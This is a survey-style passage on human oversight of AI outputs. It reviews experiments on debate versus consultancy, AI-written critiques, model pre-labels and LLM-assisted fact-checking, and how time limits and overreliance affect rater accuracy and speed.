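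In a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges more time and showed them rebuttals by paid professional writers. The judges were the more accurate half of 32 freelancers. The researchers allowed five minutes per judgment, based on how long these judges took in a pilot, so that even slow readers could finish the arguments and look at the story. All the judges saw the story and the quotes.

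Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% when they had also read counter-arguments. The remaining judgments were wrong answers or abstentions. None of these differences was statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues also tried changing the bonuses to encourage judges to abstain when unsure, but the arguments still made no reliable difference. The two experiments covered time limits from one to five minutes, and the arguments did not clearly help at any of them.

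### Debates about stories the judge cannot see

Michael and colleagues obtained a very different result by hiding the story from the judges. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, had read it, but each judge saw only their arguments and the short quotes they chose to reveal, which together averaged 3.5% of the text. Judges had unlimited time, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. They were right 84% of the time. Before the debate they could do little better than guess between two answers, because the plot was invented and they had no background knowledge of it.

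The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies, which took an average of 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7 for debates. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. That is a high rate of overreliance for people under no time limit, and more time would not have helped much if the consultant kept the decisive passage hidden.

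Some judges stopped too early even without a time limit. Each extra round lowered their score by about as much as they would gain by raising their confidence in the right answer from 80% to 83%. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could rebut the point that had persuaded them. The penalty did not affect their pay, so even a small loss of points may be enough to make people stop checking too soon.

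When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage of debate disappeared, with 78% accuracy in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 tended to repeat quotes it had already used and was bad at defending wrong answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did better with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. The judges again could not see the story, but the software marked which quotes appeared in it. Human judges got 88% right with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Over the whole project, they spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgments, an average of over nine minutes each.

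| Study | Judge's access to the story | Time per judgment | Accuracy without arguments | Accuracy with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Full text and quotes | At most 90 seconds | 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Full text and quotes | At most 5 minutes | 75% | 72–73% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotes only | No limit | About 50% (guessing) | 84% |
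| Khan and colleagues | Quotes only | Over 9 minutes on average | 60% (no quotes) | 88% |

### Time or access to the text?

The judges who benefited from debate also took the longest or had no time limit, so time could explain the pattern. But the studies also differed in several other ways. Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result differs from the earlier ones: their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, judges could ask questions, and judges could not read the story themselves.

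Later evidence weakens two of these explanations. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. When language models acted as judges, adding rounds did not make debate more accurate, and weaker judges got worse after two rounds. Human judges may benefit more from a long debate, but Khan and colleagues got their 88% with only three rounds.

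The fact that the story was hidden from judges is a better explanation, partly because it changes what "without arguments" means. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw no arguments still had the text and well-chosen quotes. The unaided judges in the later experiments had neither. Judges in those experiments could see parts of the story only through a debate, so the gain combines the effect of the arguments with the effect of the quotes inside them.

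Quotes may account for much of the benefit. In tests by Khan and colleagues, model judges were more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. Parrish and colleagues had seen the same tendency in people. But in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants supplied more quotes per round than debaters did, and debate still beat consultancy by 10 points. An opposing debater has a reason to present quotes that hurt the other side's case. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer.

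Arguments did not start to help the earlier judges as the limit rose from one minute to five, as they should have if a lack of time had been the main obstacle. With the full text available, extra time may even make arguments less useful, because the judge can spend it reading. To separate the effect of time from the effect of access to the text, an experimenter would have to vary both, giving some judges the story and others only quotes, under short and long limits, with and without arguments. None of these four studies did that, so the evidence against time as the explanation is good but indirect.

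When raters can open the source but have no time to read it, the evidence suggests that an assistant helps more by finding the relevant passage than by arguing for an answer. A second assistant with a reason to contradict the first is more useful when raters cannot open the source at all.

### Stronger models and newer tasks

QuALITY is no longer well suited to sandwiching experiments, because untimed readers are no longer clearly more capable than the best model, though five-minute readers are still less capable. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that a language model with the full story correctly answered 92.5% of two-option questions from the hard subset. Michael and colleagues had estimated the same figure as the ceiling for similar questions, since some have disputable answers. Bowman's participants improved on a model that was right about two-thirds of the time, but a hurried reader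 who overrules a model that is right more than 90% of the time will often replace a correct answer.

Researchers have since tried debate and sandwiching on other tasks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, those who stayed wrong gained more confidence after a consultancy than after a debate. The experiment compared forms of assistance rather than time limits, but its judges already had opinions on the topic, which is impossible with invented stories.

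*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to software. A non-expert gets a model to write a professional specification for a website, and the researchers count how many of the user's real requirements end up in it. They name lack of time, as well as lack of expertise, as a reason people supervise such work badly. Their system breaks the job into small questions that the user answers by choosing or ranking options, with "don't know" and "don't care" allowed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised the share of requirements met from 36% with ordinary conversation to 55%. In the main experiments, however, another language model played the user, so fatigue and lack of time did not limit how many questions were answered. The score kept improving as the number of questions grew, so a person with only ten minutes might not answer enough of them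 to benefit.

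## Do AI critiques save time or find more flaws?

A critique, like a well-chosen quote, gives a rater something specific to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques of summaries. They then measured whether raters who saw these critiques found more flaws, and how long the raters took. This work came two years before the code-review project of McAleese and colleagues.

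### Eight critiques and no time limit

Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was set in a video game. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Raters had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to find every possible critique at least 90% of the time.

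Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be. These raters could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

Assisted raters found about 50% more critiques than unassisted raters. Most of these came from the model, and raters edited only 15.3% of the ones they used. When the model had also written the summary, unassisted raters found something to criticize 54% of the time, and assisted raters 78%. Most of the extra critiques were minor, but assisted raters also reported more major and critical flaws.

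To check whether assisted raters' extra critiques were valid, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. The writers then judged the critiques that other raters found. Assisted raters caught the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters working alone, and found 0.96 valid critiques per summary instead of 0.62.

The share of critiques that were valid was similar with assistance (71%) and without it (73%). But assisted raters wrote more critiques overall, so they also wrote more invalid ones. These percentages imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with assistance and 0.23 without.

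### Where the benefit appeared

Assisted raters took about as long as the others. An earlier version of the experiment compared three amounts of help:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Critiques found | Minutes per critique found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.8 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 6.3 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

The half-minute saving with four critiques is small enough to be due to chance. In the main experiment, assisted raters took slightly longer, but only because they reported more critiques. Each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of work, and assisted and unassisted raters who found the same number took about the same time.

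If two groups spend the same time and one finds more real flaws, the benefit is a gain in accuracy. The raters working alone had no deadline and were told to be thorough, but they missed 73% of the planted flaws and stopped after six minutes, probably because they thought they had finished. The last column of the table is therefore misleading as a measure of time saved, because it implies that a rater working alone could find 1.31 critiques by continuing for about 11 minutes.

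Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help raters compare answers, which is closer to how developers collect ratings for RLHF. Assistance did make raters faster at that task. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five unaided raters. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers dropped the task because it needed much more labeling to show any effect.

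The two tasks may have given different results because they end at different points. A good critique can save time for someone choosing between two answers, who can stop after confirming one decisive flaw. Someone listing every flaw has to keep looking, and will probably use any time saved to find more. Saunders and colleagues add that their summaries took people at most about ten minutes, which left little time to save.

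These results are little evidence about what would happen under a one-minute limit. Reading even the shortest of these texts would take about six minutes, so a rater with one minute could check very little, with or without assistance. The gain from assistance could be larger or smaller than here, and the 71% validity rate might not hold, because it comes from people who had time to look at the text.

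### Fifty-minute code reviews

McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of computer code instead of summaries, using a stronger critic model called CriticGPT. Contractors who had its help began with a review the model had already filled in. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added their own.

CriticGPT alone caught many more planted bugs than contractors alone. On code in which an earlier rater had noticed bugs, contractors who used CriticGPT missed fewer serious problems than unaided contractors, but no fewer than CriticGPT alone. They did remove some of CriticGPT's nitpicks and invented bugs, though their reviews still contained more of these than reviews by unaided contractors.

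Other contractors compared the reviews without knowing who had written them. They preferred the assisted reviews to the unaided ones 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own reviews to the unaided ones 62.8% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so there is no sign that adding a person made the reviews better overall.

The critic also found problems in ordinary training data. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person looked again, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

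McAleese and colleagues reported the fifty-minute median but did not compare review times with and without CriticGPT, so we do not know whether it made reviews faster or slower.

One side experiment did limit time, giving contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The problems were so hard that the researchers had to generate many programs to find a correct one, and they suspect that the critic, which got one attempt, could not find the bugs in the wrong programs. If so, more time to read its critiques would not have helped.

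### A complete list of problems that saved no time

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of whether better critiques save time. The researchers planted problems in programs of 75 to 528 lines and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a GPT-4 review in another third, and started from a list of every planted problem in the rest. The researchers had written this list themselves but presented it as the work of an AI.

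| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes | 37 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes | 42 minutes |
| List of every planted problem | 100% | 57 minutes | 50 minutes |

Even the complete list didn't make reviews faster. The time differences weren't statistically significant, and with only 24 reviews per group, the experiment could have missed a real one. But if a perfect critic saved a lot of time, average review times should have fallen, and they rose instead.

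The developers could not know whether the list was complete. It contained four problems on average, and they reported 9.6, so they clearly kept searching. They also had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for developers who started without a list.

GPT-4's review took time to read and didn't help developers find more of the planted problems. It included only 42% of them, and developers mostly looked at the places it mentioned. Across all their reviews, developers given the AI's review commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone. They reported more problems overall, but the extra ones tended to be less serious. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own, which may catch more problems but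 will not save time.

Evidence from a workplace is harder to interpret. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that developers at one company accepted 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments. After the company introduced the tool, the average time to close a proposed code change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, but on one project it fell from about six hours to three. These times can include waiting and fixing the code, so longer times may partly reflect developers fixing more problems.

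Newer AI reviewers miss far less than GPT-4 did, at least on benchmark programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models that had to explain and fix problems accepted only 0.8% of buggy programs, but also rejected about 16% of correct ones. If 10 programs in every 100 have bugs, such a reviewer will flag about 10 buggy programs and 14 correct ones. A person working with it would have few bugs left to find but would have to dismiss many false alarms. The study didn't measure human time, but suggests a timed study to find out how much time the false alarms take up.

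### Critiques of critiques

If checking a critique takes too long, a critique of that critique might make it easier. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates answering exam questions. (This is a different group from the one that studied hurried checkers in 2024.) Some participants answered alone, some saw two earlier answers with their reasoning before giving their own, and some saw two answers and two critiques of them before giving their own.

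In the first experiment, people wrote all the answers and critiques. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% without help to 82.5% with two answers and 90.6% when critiques were added, while time stayed at about 15 minutes. On Chinese reading comprehension, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 84.4%, and time fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3.

These times leave out the people who did the earlier work. Each final answer in mathematics depended on two answers, two critiques and a last judgment, which together took about 74 minutes. For a fairer comparison, Wen and colleagues had people vote, using about the same total effort. A vote among five people who had answered alone was right 81.8% of the time, and a vote among people who had each seen two answers was right 86.6% of the time. Across all five subjects, the final judgment was zero to four percentage points more accurate than the second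 kind of vote. Each subject had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points.

The second experiment is closer to AI-assisted labeling, because AI models wrote the answers and critiques. Unaided people got 43.8% of the mathematics questions right in 23.2 minutes, and 34.4% of the English questions in 22.4 minutes. The table compares people who saw two AI answers with people who also saw two AI critiques.

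| Questions and AI model | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, with critiques | Minutes, answers only | Minutes, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% | 56.3% | 22.9 | 23.9 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% | 70.3% | 25.4 | 21.3 |
| English, smaller model | 59.4% | 67.2% | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| English, larger model | 67.2% | 64.1% | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. On average, adding critiques raised accuracy by 2.3 points and saved just under a minute, but neither effect was consistent. The answers alone saved several minutes in English but almost none in mathematics, perhaps because following someone else's proof takes about as long as attempting the problem.

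Wen and colleagues set the same limit of 20 minutes per question throughout, but enforced it through deadlines for whole batches, so people could spend longer on hard questions. Some of the averages in the table are above 20 minutes. None of these critique experiments compared different time limits, so none measured how the value of a critique changes when raters have less time.

### What critiques cost a hurried rater

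Reading critiques could take up much of a rater's time when the limit is short. If a rater sees eight critiques and spends 10 seconds reading each one, reading them all takes 80 seconds. That is 13% of a ten-minute limit and 44% of a three-minute limit. A rater with one minute would run out of time after the sixth critique.

The rater also has to check which critiques are right. Suppose that checking one against the source takes 30 seconds, that three of the eight are valid, and that the rater reads the whole list before checking critiques in random order. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found a similar share for ChatGPT. About 40% of the issues that ChatGPT raised and human reviewers had not mentioned were meaningful.

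| Time limit | Flaws confirmed with all eight critiques | Flaws confirmed with only the three valid critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 1.1 on average | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 3 |

The five invalid critiques take 200 seconds to read and check. A rater with ten minutes can do that and still have more than four minutes to look for other flaws. A rater with three minutes can check only three critiques, and on average about two of those will be invalid.

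A shorter list can therefore help a hurried rater, even if the critiques to remove are chosen at random. The four remaining critiques out of eight would include 1.5 valid ones on average. With three minutes, the rater could read and check all four, confirming 1.5 flaws instead of 1.1. With ten minutes, the rater would do worse with the shorter list, confirming 1.5 flaws instead of three. In the earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters took about six minutes and also found more flaws with eight critiques than with four.

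McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems their critic reported. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms, and the researchers did not know which balance would help raters most. The arithmetic above suggests that the best balance depends on the time limit, and that raters with little time are helped more by a critic that reports fewer problems and is right more often.

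Code critiques can also take far longer than 10 seconds to read. In the part of CriticGPT's training data that had critiques by both people and models, the models' critiques averaged 310 tokens, or roughly 230 words, while people's averaged 126 tokens. A model critique of average length would take about a minute to read at an ordinary speed.

A rater with one minute might also skip checking the critiques. In the example, a rater who simply copied the first six would report about two real flaws and four false ones. If researchers counted only the real flaws, this rater would appear to do better than the careful one, who confirmed none. An experiment with short time limits would therefore have to count false flaws as well.

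Saunders and colleagues also tried to make critiques quicker to check, by highlighting the passages that supported each one and adding a button to jump to them. Raters didn't find more flaws, but they saved a little under a minute per task. Highlighting any long phrases that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time and didn't require a model to choose the quotes.

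## When does assistance make labeling faster?

Critiques give raters more to read, which may be why they rarely saved time. A pre-label, which a model fills in and the rater accepts or corrects, can replace part of the rater's work. It saves time only if the rater can check it quickly enough and doesn't have to fix it too often.

### A break-even rule

Suppose that labeling an item from scratch takes s seconds. With a pre-label, the rater spends c seconds checking and, if the label is wrong, another f seconds fixing it. If a share e of the pre-labels is wrong, each item takes c + e × f seconds on average, so the pre-label saves time only if:

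c + e × f < s

Pre-labels save time only when their error rate is below (s − c)/f, where s is the time to label an item from scratch, c is the time to check a pre-label, and f is the time to fix a wrong one. Suppose labeling from scratch takes 60 seconds and fixing a wrong pre-label takes 50. If checking takes 20 seconds, pre-labels save time as long as fewer than 80% of them are wrong. If checking takes 45 seconds, the limit falls to 30%.

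| Share of pre-labels that are wrong | Average time if checking takes 20 seconds | Average time if checking takes 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 10% | 25 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 30% | 35 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 80% | 60 seconds | 85 seconds |

Even a perfect pre-label saves only the difference between labeling time and checking time. If the rater has to work out the answer independently to check the pre-label, that difference is close to zero. A developer may save more time by making pre-labels easier to check than by improving the model. In the example, cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% saves 10 seconds per item, while cutting the checking time from 45 seconds to 20 saves 25 seconds.

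The rule assumes that raters find every error and never change a correct label. In practice, raters miss some errors, which saves them the time needed to fix them. Suppose 30% of the pre-labels are wrong, checking a label takes 20 seconds, and fixing an error takes another 50. A rater who catches every error averages 35 seconds per item. A rater who catches half of them averages 27.5 seconds but leaves 15% of the labels wrong. If researchers measure only time, the second rater will look more productive.

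### How much time pre-labels saved

Four recent experiments timed raters with and without pre-labels. Two involved a lot of marking and clicking. In one of these, *AnnoABSA*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) asked eight computer science students with experience of the task to label opinions in restaurant reviews. For "The pizza was delicious", a rater marks "pizza" and "delicious", picks a category such as food quality, and records that the opinion is positive. Each student labeled 50 examples with a language model's suggestions and 50 others without, on separate days, and the order varied between students.

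The other marking task used surveillance-style video. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2026), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 volunteers mark where each event began and ended, name it, and say whether it was normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labeled five videos with pre-labels and five without.

The remaining two experiments required more interpretation. FrameNet is a database that groups words by the scene, or "frame", they bring to mind. "Buy" and "sell", for example, describe the same transaction from different sides. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, gave five trained annotators 311 sentences from Brazilian television news. For each relevant word, the annotators chose among more than 1,400 frames and marked which parts of the sentence filled the frame's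 roles.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label quotes from community conversations. One set of quotes came from New York, where people had discussed health and vaccination, and the other came from Boston. Workers selected every theme that applied, such as "not wanting to get the virus". The researchers had preregistered the prediction that suggestions from a language model would speed up the work.

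| Experiment | Time per | People | Without pre-labels | With pre-labels | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellwig and colleagues | Review example | 8 | 34.8 seconds | 24.2 seconds | −30.5% |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | Video | 18 | 190 seconds | 146 seconds | −23% |
| Belcavello and colleagues | Sentence | 5 | 15.0 minutes | 13.0 minutes | −13% |
| Schroeder and colleagues, New York | Quote | 410 in both sets | 54 seconds | 66 to 91 seconds | +22% to +68% |
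| Schroeder and colleagues, Boston | Quote | 410 in both sets | 72 seconds | 84 seconds | +17% |

Time savings can be larger than those in the table. Hellwig and colleagues cite other researchers who reported savings of 36% when marking X-ray images and 73% when looking for propaganda in tweets.

### Why the savings differed so much

None of the four experiments reported checking and fixing times separately, so the break-even rule can only suggest an explanation. In the restaurant task, a sentence takes a few seconds to read, but entering a label means marking two phrases and choosing from two menus. A rater who agrees with the suggestion can skip those steps. The standard deviation of raters' average times also fell from 6.9 seconds to 3.5, so the slowest raters probably saved the most time.

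The video raters saved time even though they accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged. By the rule, pre-labels can save time even when every one needs work, as long as checking and fixing them takes less time than labeling from scratch. Many of the fixes were small. On average, raters moved the start of a segment by 1.4 seconds and the end by 1.1 seconds. They also told the researchers that the suggestions mainly saved them from deciding how to divide up the video.

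An error rate alone is a poor guide to time saved, because it counts a label that is off by one second the same as one that is completely wrong. The saving in this experiment is also uncertain. The researchers estimate it at 12% to 33%, and about a quarter of the volunteers were no faster with help.

In the FrameNet task, a wrong suggestion may leave most of the work undone, because the annotator still has to understand the sentence and search for a better frame. Annotators accepted only 6.6% of the machine's pre-labels unchanged and deleted 19.7%. Pre-labels saved an average of two minutes per sentence, but the effect varied widely between documents. Annotators were 16 minutes faster per sentence on one document and 11 minutes slower on another, and they were slower on seven of the twelve documents. If every sentence is weighted equally and the document with the largest saving is left out,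 annotators were slower on average with pre-labels.

Some of this variation may come from the annotators rather than the pre-labels. Nobody labeled the same sentences twice, so each document went to different annotators in the two phases. All five also worked without pre-labels first, and practice could have made them faster in the second phase. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that pre-labels save even a little time.

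An older experiment on the same kind of task fits the rule better. According to Belcavello and colleagues, Rehbein and colleagues (2009) compared annotators who had no pre-labels, pre-labels from an automatic system, or expert labels to which the researchers had added errors. Annotators were faster with the altered expert labels than with no pre-labels, but overall, pre-labeling had no statistically significant effect on time.

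Suggestions could save little time in the theme-labeling task, because workers had to read a quote of about 100 words and decide which themes applied whether or not they saw suggestions. Selecting a theme then took only a click. Suggestions also take time to read, so checking even perfect ones could take longer than labeling from scratch.

Labeling speed also varied with how the suggestions appeared. Workers took 78 seconds per New York quote when GPT-4's suggestions appeared as a list below the quote, and 66 seconds when the suggestions were already highlighted in the form. With the highlighted version, workers didn't have to copy the suggestions into the form. The slowest group, at 91 seconds, saw a list of suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1.

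The comparison somewhat overstates the time that assistance adds, because assisted workers also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. That extra question might account for much of the 12-second difference with highlighted suggestions. It is less likely to account for all of the 24 to 37 extra seconds workers took with the lists, since it was a single multiple-choice question. Without the question, assistance might have made no difference to time or saved a few seconds, but a large saving is unlikely.

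### What happened to the labels

Hellwig and colleagues did not measure the quality of their raters' labels, so some of the 30.5% saving may come from errors that raters missed. The other three experiments had no gold labels, because their tasks allow more than one reasonable answer. Their researchers looked instead at agreement between raters, the variety of labels and how closely the labels followed the machine's suggestions.

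Agreement between raters is a poor measure of accuracy when they have seen the same pre-label, because five people who accept the same wrong suggestion agree perfectly. In the video experiment, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67 with pre-labels, on a scale where 1 means identical labels and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Gutiérrez and colleagues found that when raters marked the same event, their start times varied 27% less with pre-labels and their end times 42% less. Event names varied about as much as they did without pre-labels, and judgments of normal or abnormal varied slightly less. This suggests that pre-labels mostly made people agree about when events happened rather than what they were. The closer agreement would be harmless if the original timing differences came from imprecise clicking. The researchers acknowledge that a study of this size could have missed a subtle change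 in how people interpreted the events.

The FrameNet labels were slightly less complete with assistance. Annotators filled in 90.7% of the roles that the guidelines require when they started from the machine's labels, compared with 95.8% when they worked from scratch. The machine alone filled in only 34.2%, so annotators added most of the roles it had missed.

Belcavello and colleagues also report that pre-labels made the labels more diverse, with 81 different frames per document instead of 68. But annotators covered more sentences when they had pre-labels, and the number of different frames per sentence barely changed (3.74 with pre-labels and 3.80 without). Pre-labels may have led annotators to label sentences they would otherwise have skipped, but there is little sign that people interpreted each sentence in more varied ways.

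Labels changed most in the experiment where assistance saved no time. Schroeder and colleagues labeled each quote with the themes that at least three of five workers had selected. These themes overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when workers had no assistance, and by 81% to 87% when they had seen GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. This changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. Unassisted workers found four quotes in which people said they based their vaccination decision on data, while workers who saw a list of suggestions found 19.

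The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would have missed, so the change does not prove that the labels got worse. Assisted workers were also more confident, and did no worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task. But a developer who uses such labels to test the model that suggested them will get an inflated score. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against unassisted labels, but 0.79 when the same output was compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones.) Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

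### When fixing a label takes more effort

If calling a pre-label wrong creates extra work, raters have a reason to accept it, even when a developer is counting on them to fix every error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers, each of whom checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure, "according to the AI", for a particular year and type of emission. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control which were wrong.

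All participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. A randomly chosen half also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven tables, which contained four wrong figures.

Participants who had to enter the right figure marked fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, time spent, attitudes toward AI and other factors.

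The extra work therefore raised overreliance without lowering overall accuracy. The effect on accuracy would probably depend on the AI's error rate. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, far more than a developer would normally tolerate. With a more accurate AI, people would have fewer wrong figures to miss and more right ones to reject by mistake, so requiring a correction might improve accuracy. Looking for the right figure could also show some people that the AI's figure was right after all.

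Where missed errors are a concern, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the pre-labels and another correct the ones the first group rejects. This removes the reason to accept a doubtful figure, but a second person then has to read the table too. That makes each correction take longer, so under the break-even rule, pre-labels have to be right more often to save time.

The experiment cannot show whether the pre-labels saved time, because every participant had them. They may not have saved much, because a person checking an emissions figure still has to find the right cell in the table, and typing the number after that takes little time. Participants spent about as long on tables with correct pre-labels (55 seconds) as on tables with wrong ones (54 seconds), which is consistent with their having spent most of their time reading the table.

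Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. More time would probably not have helped much with those errors, because participants lacked the necessary knowledge. Participants who spent longer on the task caught more wrong figures overall, but they also rejected more correct ones.

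A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues had reduced overreliance by paying more for every maze solved correctly, but here only the most accurate 10% of participants received a bonus, worth 75 pence. Many people may have thought they had no chance of getting it. Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more negative views were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures. A developer who recruits only AI enthusiasts may therefore get labels that contain more of the model's mistakes.

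### Asking a language model instead of searching

Checking a claim or comparing two products requires information that isn't on the screen. A language model can save time by replacing a search. Two experiments without time limits measured how this affects accuracy, using questions with known right answers.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group saw ten Wikipedia passages chosen by a search system, averaging 188 words each. Another saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. Each group had 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims.

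In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 90 people choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5. Each person made five choices, and the last involved a car whose cargo space the language model often got wrong.

| | Ordinary search | Language model |
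|---|---|---|
| **Fact-checking:** time per claim | 2.5 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54% | 35% |
| **Choosing a car:** time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Accuracy on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the choice where the model often erred | 93% | 47% |

Using the language model cut the time needed by more than half in both experiments. When the model was right, people who used it were about as accurate as people who searched, or more accurate. When it was wrong, the fact-checkers who used it did worse than a third group with no help, who got 49% of the same claims right.

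People do not seem to have noticed when they needed to slow down. The fact-checkers spent about as long on claims that ChatGPT had judged wrongly as on those it had judged correctly. The times for choosing a car are averages over all five choices, but the results of the last choice show how little people checked. Of the 51 people who used the language model, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 received a right answer and chose the right car. Nobody caught an error, so the accuracy of 47% is the share of people who received a right answer from the model.

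Whether people got a wrong answer depended partly on how they queried the tool. Most of those who made a single query and got a wrong answer had copied in the whole question. The 11 people who made four or more queries all received accurate information. Extra queries took time, so part of the speed advantage came from making fewer of them, which also led to more errors.

Overall, people in the fact-checking experiment got 74% of the claims right with ChatGPT's explanations and 73% with passages, so the explanations appear to save a minute and a half without lowering accuracy. This result depends on how often ChatGPT was right, which was 78% of the time. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, people would be equally accurate with either kind of help when using a model that was right about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 82% right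 with explanations and 77% with passages.

Current models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments, so a repeat would probably favor the language model more on average, even if people were no better at catching its errors. The claims that a better model gets wrong may be the hardest for people to judge, in which case the accuracies in the table are too optimistic.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people the source passages as well as the explanation removed the time saving. People who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. The researchers also tried showing one explanation of why a claim was true next to another of why it was false. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where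 the single explanation was right.

Warnings about doubtful information worked better in the car task. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues colored measurements red when the model gave them a low probability. On the choice where the model tended to err, accuracy was 26% without colors, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when green also marked higher-probability measurements. People who saw the colors were more likely to ask a second question, which took some extra time.

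Such warnings could preserve much of the time saved, because people can check the doubtful items carefully and accept the rest quickly. However, the experiment's conditions favored the warnings, because the researchers set up the last choice so that the model would probably be wrong and have low confidence. When a model is confidently wrong, the same system would color the error green.

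## Does time pressure make people follow wrong advice?

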